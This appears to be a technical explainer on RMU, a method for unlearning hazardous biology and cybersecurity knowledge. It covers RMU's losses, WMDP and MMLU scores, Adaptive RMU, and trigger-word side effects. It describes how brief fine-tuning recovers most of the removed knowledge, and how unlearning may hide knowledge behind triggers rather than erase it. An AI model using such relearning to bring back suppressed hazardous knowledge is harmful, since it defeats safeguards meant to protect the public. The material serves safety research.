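# RMU unlearning with random activation targets, and how well it survives fine-tuning

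## What unlearning is meant to do and how it is tested

Machine unlearning techniques aim to make a trained AI model lose part of what it has learned while keeping the rest. They first drew attention as a way to erase particular records from a model in response to privacy law. Safety researchers later applied the idea to whole fields of knowledge, such as the parts of virology that could help someone build a biological weapon. One of the best-known methods for this is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) by Li, Pan and colleagues. RMU retrains a language model so that text on a hazardous subject pushes the model's internal activations toward one fixed random vector, which badly degrades its answers on that subject. Researchers have since disputed whether this removes the knowledge or only makes it hard to access. One test that takes little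 compute is to train the model briefly again and check whether the knowledge returns.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most later work on model internals has adopted the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small, ordinary neural network), which handles each token separately.

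Each part computes something from the list of numbers it receives and adds the result to that list. For the MLP block, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) writes this as h ← h + MLP(h), where h is one token's list. The running total is called the token's residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total into scores, called logits, one for each token that could come next.

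An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so one can treat it as a point, or a vector, in a space with that many dimensions. Because layers add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there for all the later ones to read, unless one of them cancels it. (Real models also rescale the stream before each block reads it, a step that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, leaves out of its equations for simplicity.)

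A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next, while its activations exist only as it processes a particular text. What a model has learned about poliovirus is stored in its weights. When a prompt calls for that knowledge, it affects the activations, which can then affect the answer. A method can therefore block the answer by disrupting the activations while leaving most of the learned weights unchanged.

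### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text. Each step measures how far the model is from some target and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Developers fine-tune raw models to turn them into polite assistants. RMU uses fine-tuning to disturb a model's activations, and anyone who wants to undo RMU can use it too.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that takes less. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W₀ + BA and training changes only B and A. This addition is called a low-rank adapter, and its rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. B starts at zero, so the adapter does not change the model before training. In GPT-3, a square weight matrix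 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a rank-two adapter for it has 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough for the tasks they tried. An adapter this small has little room to store new facts, which matters for interpreting the result when such an adapter restores a model's score on hundreds of biology questions.

### What unlearning promises beyond refusal

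The usual safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse. Ask it how to make a pathogen more virulent and it declines. The knowledge is still there, though, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering anyway. Unlearning promises that a tricked model has nothing to tell. The Center for AI Safety, in its own announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*, made the contrast in these terms: existing safeguards teach a model to suppress what it knows, while unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". (The announcement describes the first release, with a forerunner of RMU under the name CUT.)

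The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unlearning should ideally hold up against attempts to extract the removed knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. It also warns that methods often fail to do this robustly and can damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

A developer works with two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject the model should forget, and the retain set represents everything on which its behavior should not change. Li and colleagues did not train on the test questions, because they wanted their method to remove knowledge of a whole field using a limited sample of documents.

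### Who holds the weights

How much protection unlearning gives depends on who can change the model afterwards. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send prompts, and sometimes training data, through an interface, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models' weights private. Such a company may let customers fine-tune its model through an interface. A malicious customer could use this access to restore hazardous knowledge, but the company can run the unlearning procedure again before serving the fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues therefore did not require RMU to withstand fine-tuning after unlearning. They also proposed that the company keep an unaltered copy for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, since much of this knowledge is useful to defenders.

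Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can modify them arbitrarily. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call such modification the defining challenge for the safety of open-weight models. Li and colleagues thought unlearning before release would still stop people from misusing a model exactly as downloaded, but wrote that it does not deal with relearning, in which someone fine-tunes the unlearned model to get the knowledge back.

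Fine-tuning is a reasonable test of RMU, even though RMU's designers excluded it, because it can be used to measure whether the knowledge is still in the weights. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave themselves full access to the weights and conceded that this differs from the setting RMU assumes. Although fine-tuning is an attack on open models, the result also matters to closed providers. If the knowledge is still there, a provider's safety depends on nobody finding a prompt that reaches it, as it already did with refusal training.

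### The WMDP questions and MMLU

Testing unlearning requires measuring hazardous knowledge without publishing any. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) attempts this with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

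The questions are a proxy because they cover material that is closely related to the dangerous knowledge, leads up to it or forms a component of it. One sample question is which mutation often appears when poliovirus adapts to growth in cell culture. The assumption is that a model that lacks this related knowledge will also lack the dangerous knowledge, and there is some evidence for it. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights, was close on the withheld and public questions, both before and after RMU.

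The model sees a question and four options, and its answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit. WMDP accuracy is the share of questions for which that letter is correct, and blind guessing gives 25%. Łucki and colleagues point out that this method can detect knowledge a model would refuse to share in conversation, because the four letters can be ranked by their logits even if the model would refuse to answer.

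Li and colleagues note that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since building a weapon takes much more than facts. A model with no knowledge of biology can also score well above 25% if it has learned to guess from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They also gave three language models the options without the questions and dropped every item that the models could still get right, which left 868 of the 1,273.

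WMDP accuracy alone is not enough to judge unlearning, because a completely wrecked model would also score 25%. Researchers therefore also report accuracy on MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, which has 15,908 four-choice questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing again gives 25%. Successful unlearning greatly lowers WMDP accuracy while barely lowering MMLU accuracy. However, because the MMLU score is an average across subjects, it can hide serious damage to one or two of them, most likely those closest to the forget set, such as virology.

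### What a low score can mean

Suppose a model's WMDP accuracy falls from 64% to 30% after unlearning, while its MMLU accuracy barely changes. The facts may be gone from the weights, or they may still be there but something may be disrupting the computation that uses them to choose an answer. The score would be the same in both cases because it measures only which answers the model chooses.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the difference exact. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948. Imagine a world in which it was 1949, and a model trained there in the same way and then unlearned. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, nobody who inspects the two sets of weights could tell which model came from which world. In their notation, Y is the answer to the question, θ the weights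 after training and U the unlearning procedure, and removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers attack the model and see what they recover. If fine-tuning on text that does not contain the answers brings the answers back, they must have been in the weights all along. If an attack fails, the facts may be gone, or the attack may have been a poor one. When the fine-tuning text does contain the answers, a rise in accuracy is ambiguous because the model may have relearned the subject. Researchers then have to check whether it learned faster than a model that never knew the subject.

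Recent surveys treat this as a problem for the whole field. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes between suppressing outputs under ordinary prompting, weakening knowledge inside the model, and true forgetting, which would hold even against someone with the weights. It lists true forgetting as an open challenge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that recovery tests can change how methods compare, and that stronger suppression need not mean better removal. Li and colleagues had doubts about RMU from the start, writing that because it changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

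### The recovered share

Studies of relearning start from different models and end at different accuracies, so a common yardstick helps. The recovered share is the part of the lost accuracy that an intervention brings back:

recovered share = (accuracy after the intervention − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

It is 0% if nothing returns and 100% if the model is back where it began. Łucki and colleagues measured 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions for the original Zephyr-7B, 29.9% for its RMU version, and 61.6% after they fine-tuned that version on ten texts from the retain set. The recovered share is

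(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 ≈ 92%.

In questions rather than percentages, RMU cost the model about 440 correct answers on balance, and fine-tuning returned a little over 400.

The recovered share is measured relative to the accuracy lost in unlearning, so small errors change it more when unlearning removed little. On the biology questions above, an error of one percentage point in the final accuracy moves the recovered share by about three points. On the cybersecurity questions, Zephyr-7B started at only 44% accuracy, so unlearning could remove much less, and the same error moves the share about twice as far. This is one reason Łucki and colleagues base their main results on biology.

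Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which differs from the recovered share. They divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting anything from either. If the original model scored 64.4%, an unlearned model that recovered nothing and scored 25% by guessing would have a recovery rate of 39% but a recovered share of zero.

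## How RMU trains a model to scramble its activations

RMU uses two copies of one model. One stays frozen, as a record of how the model processed text before unlearning, and RMU changes the other. Training is based only on the changing copy's activations at one layer, ℓ, not on its answers. It adjusts the weights so that hazardous text produces activations at an arbitrary point, while ordinary text produces the same activations as in the frozen copy.

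### The target vector and the two losses

Li and colleagues choose the arbitrary point before training starts. They draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry of an activation, with every value equally likely, and scale the resulting vector to length 1 to get u. The target vector is c·u, where c is a constant. As the Alignment Forum post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* points out, u then stays the same throughout training. In Zephyr-7B, an activation has 4,096 entries and c is 6.5, so each entry of the target is between 0 and about 0.18.

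Write M_updated(t) for the activation of token t at layer ℓ in the copy being trained, and M_frozen(t) for the same activation in the frozen copy. For a text from the forget set with n tokens, the forget loss is

L_forget = (1/n) Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

and for a text from the retain set it is the retain loss that counts:

L_retain = (1/n) Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

Both are averages over the texts in a batch. Training minimizes their weighted sum,

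L = L_forget + α·L_retain,

where α is the retain weight. The forget loss gives every token the same target, so the name of a virus and the comma after it should both end up at c·u. An activation normally differs from token to token, and those differences are what later layers work with. If the forget loss reached zero, no differences would be left at layer ℓ.

At the first step the two copies are identical, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget loss changes the weights. The retain loss grows once activations on ordinary text change, and it is heavily weighted. For Zephyr-7B, with c = 6.5 and α = 1200, a drift of 0.19 in activations on ordinary text adds about as much to the total loss as leaving hazardous activations 6.5 away from the target (1200 × 0.19² ≈ 43, and 6.5² ≈ 42).

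### The weights that change

Li and colleagues found it enough to compute the loss at layer ℓ alone and to update only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. This saves memory, which let them apply the method to a model with 34 billion weights. Within the three layers, they update only the MLP blocks and leave the attention weights unchanged, because they believe the MLP blocks encode the model's knowledge.

For both losses to be small at once, the three MLP blocks must move the residual stream to c·u on hazardous text, while on other text they must add almost exactly what they added before training. Training therefore has to make the blocks switch between these behaviors based on whatever distinguishes the forget set from the retain set in the activations they receive.

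Both losses measure only how the model's activations move, not whether it still stores a fact. The MLP blocks that RMU changes may lose some knowledge as a side effect, but RMU leaves the weights of every layer after ℓ unchanged. In Zephyr-7B, that is 24 of the 32 layers.

### The training texts

The biology forget set consists of PubMed papers that the question writers had used to generate the WMDP biology questions. RMU therefore trains on the literature behind the questions, which makes them a weaker test of whether it generalizes to a whole field than they might seem. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for passages on offensive techniques, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored 9 or higher. Training alternates between one update on a biology batch and one on a cybersecurity batch.

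"The WMDP Benchmark" does not use RMU to unlearn chemistry. It describes its chemistry questions as useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, but expresses less confidence that unlearning this knowledge would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on all kinds of subjects, as the retain set. They had also collected texts closer to each hazardous subject, including general biology papers that avoided the forbidden topics and GitHub passages on matters such as databases and operating systems. These were expected to help the model distinguish hazardous material from harmless material in the same field. But the method worked better when the retain set's content clearly differed from the forget set's, because training on closely related text can reteach the model what the forget loss is meant to remove.

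### Settings for the three models

For Zephyr-7B, ℓ is layer 7, so RMU changes layers 5, 6 and 7. (The Alignment Forum post counts activations at the start of a layer instead of the end, so it calls the same point layer 8.) The length c is 6.5 and the retain weight is 1200. Li and colleagues also applied RMU to two larger open chat models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They set c to 300 for both, and the retain weight to 350 for Yi-34B and 1600 for Mixtral-8x7B.

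The gap between 6.5 and 300 shows how much c depends on the model. The target has to be long compared with the activations it replaces, and the length of those activations varies between models. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) adapted RMU's idea to stop models from completing harmful answers, but objected that the length of such a target needs extensive tuning. Dang, Pham and colleagues later proposed Adaptive RMU, which ties the target's length to that of the original activations.

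### CUT, the earlier version

The first release of the WMDP paper, in March 2024, described a more elaborate method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). Its target had a meaning. For a keyword such as "bioterrorism", Li and colleagues gave the frozen model one prompt calling it a novice at the subject and another calling it an expert, and subtracted the second activation from the first:

h = M_frozen(novice prompt) − M_frozen(expert prompt)

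They hoped this difference would point from knowledge toward its absence. CUT's forget loss pulled hazardous activations toward M_frozen(t) + c·h, the original activation shifted a long way in the novice-like direction. They set c to 50 and picked h at random for each batch from a set with one direction per keyword. The retain loss was the same as RMU's.

A model steered this way was meant to answer like someone who had never studied the subject. Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, did not support this explanation. The method worked because it increased the norm of the activations, and the direction of the increase hardly mattered. A random direction was enough, so the prompts and keywords were no longer needed. The original activation was also dropped from the target, which probably changed little because it is small compared with a large enough shift. The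 project's notes, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, date the switch to 23 April 2024 and describe RMU as simpler, with similar performance.

The scores fit that description. CUT had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by 36 points on biology and 18 on cybersecurity, while RMU lowered it by 32.5 and 16. The comparison is approximate because the developers revised the WMDP questions on the same day, cutting their number from 4,157 to 3,668.

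More recent experiments support the claim that direction matters little for forgetting, but show that it matters for other things. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with vectors that represent concepts. To get a vector for truthfulness, for example, they trained a linear classifier to tell activations on true answers from activations on false ones, and used its weights as the direction. Like CUT, their method adds the vector to the original activation. Zephyr-7B's accuracy, averaged over the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with a random vector and to 28.2% with the truthfulness vector. On Mistral-7B, the two vectors did equally well.

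The models behaved differently on other tasks. With the truthfulness vector, Zephyr-7B gained about seven points on one form of TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, compared with one point with the random vector. A refusal vector had a much larger effect on Llama-3-8B. The original model refused 4% of a set of harmless requests, the version trained with a random vector refused 5%, and the version trained with the refusal vector refused all of them. WMDP accuracy was similar for the two trained versions, at 34% with the random vector and 32% with the refusal vector.

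Pushing activations toward a meaningless direction lowers WMDP accuracy without pushing the model toward some unrelated habit. This is hard to reconcile with the original idea that RMU turns the model into a novice. If almost any long vector works, the most likely reason is that it overwhelms the information the activation carried before.

### How random the random vector is

Although u is random, two runs of RMU would push activations in related directions. Li and colleagues draw u with all positive entries, so every possible u points into the same orthant of the space.

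Call the list before scaling v, with d entries drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An entry has a mean of 1/2, and its square has a mean of 1/3. When d is large, the sums over entries come very close to their expected values:

‖v‖² ≈ d/3

For a second, independent list w, each product vᵢwᵢ has a mean of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so

v · w ≈ d/4

The cosine of the angle between the two is their product divided by both lengths:

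cos(v, w) ≈ (d/4) / (d/3) = 3/4

Scaling does not change angles, so the same holds for u. Two independent draws are about 41 degrees apart, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart. With 4,096 entries, the cosine typically differs from 0.75 by only about 0.005.

The average of all possible draws follows from the same numbers. Each entry of u is vᵢ/‖v‖, with a mean of about (1/2)/√(d/3) = (√3/2)/√d. The mean vector has d such entries, so its length is

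√d × (√3/2)/√d = √3/2 ≈ 0.87

Squaring this gives 3/4 again, because the expected dot product of two independent draws is the squared length of their mean. The mean points along the diagonal, the direction in which all entries are equal. Every u therefore has a component of roughly 0.87 along the diagonal and one of roughly 0.5 in a random direction perpendicular to it (0.87² + 0.5² ≈ 1). Someone who knows only how u is sampled can match it with a cosine similarity of about 0.87 by guessing the diagonal.

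If u were spread evenly over all directions, none of this would hold. The mean would be zero and two draws would be nearly perpendicular. Dang and colleagues assume such a u when they prove that a random vector is unlikely to line up with a concept. Their bound says that the cosine between u and any fixed concept vector stays within ε of zero with probability at least

1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, that is almost 99%. RMU's u lacks this guarantee because its cosine with a concept is about 0.87 times the concept's cosine with the diagonal, plus a small random part. It therefore stays near zero only for concepts that are nearly orthogonal to the diagonal.

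The difference becomes practical if one draws a new vector at every step. Write m for the mean of u. The expected squared distance from an activation a to a fresh target is

E‖a − c·u‖² = ‖a − c·m‖² + c²(1 − ‖m‖²)

The second term does not depend on a, so training toward targets that keep changing pulls activations, on average, toward the single point c·m. If the targets' entries are positive, this point lies 0.87c from the origin, nearly as far as a fixed target. If the entries are centered on zero, the point is the origin, and the pulls in different directions cancel.

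Two experiments support this. Zou and colleagues tried several loss functions for their own method, including one that used a new random vector at each step. Training with that loss worked when the vectors were positive and failed when they were centered on zero. Dang and colleagues compared a fixed vector with one redrawn at each step, using directions spread evenly around zero. The fixed vector cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy to 26.5%, and the model's activations on hazardous text ended up with a cosine similarity of 0.11 to the original ones. The redrawn vector left accuracy at 53.1% and the similarity at 0.98. Dang and colleagues' target adds the vector to the original activation, so redrawn vectors that average to zero train the model to leave its activations unchanged.

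Dang and colleagues conclude that the vector has to be fixed before training, which is right for the kind of vector they used. RMU's positive vectors would probably still work if redrawn during training. However, Zou and colleagues' result comes from a different task, and they also report that training with a constant random unit vector failed to converge there. The geometry may also explain why CUT worked while switching vectors from batch to batch, because its novice-minus-expert differences presumably had much in common.

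### Scores on WMDP and MMLU

Li and colleagues tested each model before and after RMU on WMDP, MMLU and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in short conversations. The Zephyr-7B figures also appear on the model card for the Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU*, the released version that many later studies attack.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
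| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

(Łucki and colleagues' biology scores for Zephyr-7B, used earlier to work out the recovered share, differ from these by about a point.)

Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy started 38.7 points above guessing, and RMU removed 32.5 of those points, or 84%. In all three models and both subjects, RMU removed between 78% and 89% of the accuracy above guessing. The larger models started with higher accuracy and ended up at about the same level as the small one. MMLU accuracy fell by one or two points.

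Earlier unlearning methods handled this trade-off much worse. In Li and colleagues' comparison for the first release, LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy by 13 points and still left it at 59.5% on biology. SSD lowered MMLU accuracy by 17 points and left the model at 55.2% on biology. LLMU was designed for harmful or copyrighted outputs and SSD for image classifiers, so they may not have performed at their best here. Still, RMU was the first method to bring WMDP accuracy close to guessing without badly damaging the model, which is why so much later work starts from it.

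These scores are for the model immediately after training. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on its activations, and the probes did little better than guessing. However, fine-tuning the model on cybersecurity text restored its lost accuracy.

### Losses in nearby subjects

Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on MMLU fell only slightly, but its accuracy fell sharply in the subjects closest to the forget set. It dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, about the level of guessing, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. The questions in both subjects cover introductory material that Li and colleagues had wanted the model to keep. These subjects make up only 266 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU's test set, but they account for about 64 of the roughly 140 correct answers the model lost overall.

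CUT had done similar damage. In the detailed scores from the first release, the damage is smaller in subjects further from the unlearned material. Zephyr-7B's accuracy barely changed in college biology (65.3% before, 64.6% after) and fell three points in college computer science. Yi-34B's accuracy fell more, from 84% to 46% in computer security and from 67% to 52% in college computer science, which has little to do with hacking.

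Li and colleagues also used CUT to unlearn ordinary school subjects, with textbooks as the forget set, and tested a neighboring subject each time. Unlearning physics lowered physics accuracy from 38.8% to 22.2% and barely changed mathematics accuracy. Unlearning economics lowered econometrics accuracy by nine points. The worst case was unlearning law, which lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, a subject the model was supposed to retain, from 71.3% to 32.4% and the MMLU average by almost eight points.

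They attribute the damage in virology and computer security to the retain set. Wikitext has few passages on introductory virology, so the retain loss does little to train the model to treat such text differently from a paper on enhancing viruses, and the model scrambles its activations on both. A retain set of ordinary biology papers would separate the two more precisely, but it could also reteach the model the forgotten material, which is why they had decided against using those papers.

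## What scrambled activations do to the model's answers

In Zephyr-7B, RMU scrambles activations at layer 7, but the model computes the scores that decide its answer 24 layers later. RMU leaves the weights of those later layers unchanged, so they process the random target c·u as they would any other activation. The model produces gibberish, a guess or a confident mistake, depending on how those layers transform c·u.

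### From the target vector to the next token

Suppose training worked perfectly, so that every token of a hazardous question had the activation c·u after layer ℓ. Attention in the next layer takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens' activations. Those vectors would all be identical, so their average would be the same whatever the weights. The MLP block would then receive the same input at every token, and the tokens' activations would stay identical to each other through the last layer. A question about poliovirus and a question about anthrax would produce identical logits, so the model would pick the same letter for both. It would get about a quarter of the benchmark right if the correct letters are evenly spread.

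Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyze the more realistic case in which activations land close to the target. They write an activation on forget text as c·u + ε, where ε is a small, normally distributed error with mean zero and covariance ηI. Let g stand for all the layers after ℓ, and W for the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. For a small error,

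logits ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output of g responds to small changes around c·u. The logits then follow a normal distribution with mean W·g(c·u) and covariance η·W·J·Jᵀ·Wᵀ. The mean is the same for every prompt, because RMU fixes c and u before training. The prompt can influence the answer only through ε.

The formula implies that the logits hardly depend on the prompt. Dang and colleagues infer that the logits also become random and that the model loses confidence, but W·g(c·u) could still give one token a much higher logit than the rest, and the model would then give the same wrong answer with great confidence. They also suggest that a larger c adds randomness, since the variance of c·u grows with c². But RMU draws u only once, so that variance describes how much models trained with different vectors would differ, not how uncertain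 any one of them is.

To measure the model's confidence, Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B all 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, both before RMU and after RMU with c set to 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model generated 30 tokens per question, always choosing the token with the highest logit, and the researchers recorded that logit, the MaxLogit. The original model's values were widely spread. After RMU, they formed a narrower, roughly bell-shaped distribution with a lower peak.

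Logits that hardly depend on the prompt would produce this narrowing. The lower peak suggests less confidence but does not prove it, because a token's probability depends on how far its logit is above the others. If every logit fell by five, the MaxLogit would also fall by five, but the probabilities would not change.

The same insensitivity hinders gradient-based searches for adversarial prompts. Changing a prompt's wording barely affects what the later layers receive, so the gradients give little information about which changes would help.

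### How long the target has to be

This analysis assumes that activations end up near the target, which depends on c. Dang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between u and the activations on the forget set. It rose with c, and at c = 5 and c = 10 the values peaked near 1, meaning that most activations pointed almost exactly along u. They derive this relationship from the Jacobian of the later layers, but simple geometry may be enough to explain it. If training leaves a remainder of length 1 perpendicular to u, the cosine is

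c / √(c² + 1)

which is 0.71 for c = 1, 0.98 for c = 5 and above 0.99 for c = 10. The same remainder matters less when the target is longer. (The measurement uses the average activation over all tokens of a text, so individual tokens may be further off.)

WMDP accuracy also fell further as c increased, but at large values MMLU accuracy dropped substantially too. So c has to be large enough to overwhelm hazardous activations without doing much damage elsewhere.

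### Why later layers need a longer target

The right length also depends on the layer. To compare layers, Dang and colleagues measured noise sensitivity, which is how much a fixed disturbance ξ at one layer changes the result at a later one:

noise sensitivity = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

Here h is the average activation on the forget set, and g stands for the layers between the two points. In the original Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, deeper layers were less sensitive, so scrambling them takes a larger disturbance.

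A likely reason is that activations in the residual stream get longer as layers add to them. Each block rescales the activations before using them, so a disturbance of fixed length has less effect on a long activation than on a short one. This could also explain why layer 8 became much less sensitive to noise after RMU stretched the activations at layer 7.

Dang and colleagues then ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, keeping c at 6.5. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 on. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text started shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length did not change, and the forget loss never converged.

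RMU can lengthen activations but not shorten them, perhaps because lengthening only requires the MLP blocks to add one large vector whenever they detect hazardous text. To reach a target shorter than the original activation, they would have to cancel most of what earlier layers added, which is different for every token.

The required length can grow quickly at deeper layers. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to add a truthfulness vector to its activations, and chose a length of 14 at layer 7, 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30. Even with these adjustments, average WMDP accuracy was somewhat higher at the deeper layers, with 28.2% at layer 7, 30.1% at layer 15 and 32.0% at layer 30.

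### Adaptive RMU

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed length c with a multiple of the original activation's length:

target = β · ‖M_frozen(t)‖ · u

The direction u and the retain loss do not change. Dang and colleagues tried β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5, which makes the target five times as long as the original activation at any layer. A developer still has to tune β but does not have to search for a new c at each layer.

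Across layers 3 to 10, Adaptive RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by an average of 13.1 points more than RMU did on biology and 3.6 points more on cybersecurity. Across layers 11 to 31, where a target vector with a fixed length of c = 6.5 is too short, the average differences were 15.6 points on biology and 9.6 points on cybersecurity.

Adaptive RMU helps less at layer 7, where plain RMU already works well. Switching from RMU to Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy from 28.8% to 23.7%, cybersecurity accuracy from 28.8% to 26.5%, and MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 55.0%. The five-point drop on biology only took the model from slightly above chance to slightly below it, while MMLU fell by almost two points. Adaptive RMU is therefore mainly useful for making the method work at other layers, and much less as an improvement on RMU with a well-tuned c.

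*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reran both methods on Zephyr-7B and found nearly the same trade-off. Average WMDP accuracy was 28.4% and MMLU accuracy was 56.9% with RMU, compared with 26.0% and 55.0% with Adaptive RMU.

Both methods did much worse when Chen and colleagues replaced Wikitext with a retain set from the same field as the forget set. About 21% of single words overlapped between the two biology sets and 28% between the two cybersecurity sets. RMU left biology accuracy at 48.5% and Adaptive RMU left it at 49.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell to about 52% and 51%, respectively. A longer target vector does not help much if the forget loss and the retain loss move similar activations toward different values.

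The paper's own method, SRMU, gives each entry of the target a different size, depending on how active that entry is on the forget set compared with the retain set. With the overlapping texts, it lowered biology accuracy to 38.3%, with MMLU accuracy at 52.5%. This is better than the other two methods, but biology accuracy is still well above random guessing.

### One hazardous word in a harmless question

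The model learns little from either of RMU's training sets about harmless questions that mention a pathogen. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested such questions in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, following an earlier experiment by Thaker and colleagues. They replaced one random wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. For example, the options for a question about facial nerve damage might be three kinds of paralysis and "SARS-CoV-2".

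This should make the questions slightly easier, since one option is now obviously wrong. The original Zephyr-7B did improve, from 58.4% to 59.8%. But the RMU version fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, even though the correct answer was still among the options and the subject of the question had not changed.

Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. In their account, the forget set acts as the poisoned data. RMU repeatedly pairs words such as "SARS-CoV-2" with the target vector, so the model learns to produce scrambled activations when those words appear in the input, even in a question about anatomy. Unlike in an attack, this effect is unintended and gives the model no new malicious ability. The account also implies that unlearning hides knowledge behind a trigger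 instead of erasing it.

Consistent with this explanation, two-word phrases did more damage when they were more typical of the hazardous document they came from, as measured by the similarity between the text embeddings of the phrase and the document. Accuracy on the altered questions also fell as c increased, which is a drawback of unlearning at deeper layers because they need a larger c.

For their mathematical analysis, Dang and colleagues assume that a trigger word adds normally distributed noise with mean zero to the activation. They support this with a plot of the changes at layer 7 along their two main directions of variation, where the values look roughly normal and center near zero. The plot is weak evidence, because the usual way of finding these directions subtracts the mean first. A mean of zero is also hard to reconcile with the backdoor account, which would predict a consistent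 shift toward c·u.

The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), changes only the retain loss. At each training step, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to the frozen model's activation on retain text, and the model being trained has to match the noisy activation. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. The third method adds a fixed random vector to the original activation instead of replacing that activation.

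| Method | MMLU | MMLU with the inserted word | The same, with RNA | WMDP without → with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 → 29.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 28.6 → 30.0 |
| Added random vector | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 28.4 → 29.6 |

With RMU, RNA closed about 40% of the gap to the original model's 59.8% on the altered questions. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting, closed roughly half as much, reaching 49.7% and 49.4%. RNA helped Adaptive RMU far more, while weight decay and dropout made it worse. None of the three methods changed ordinary MMLU accuracy by more than half a point.

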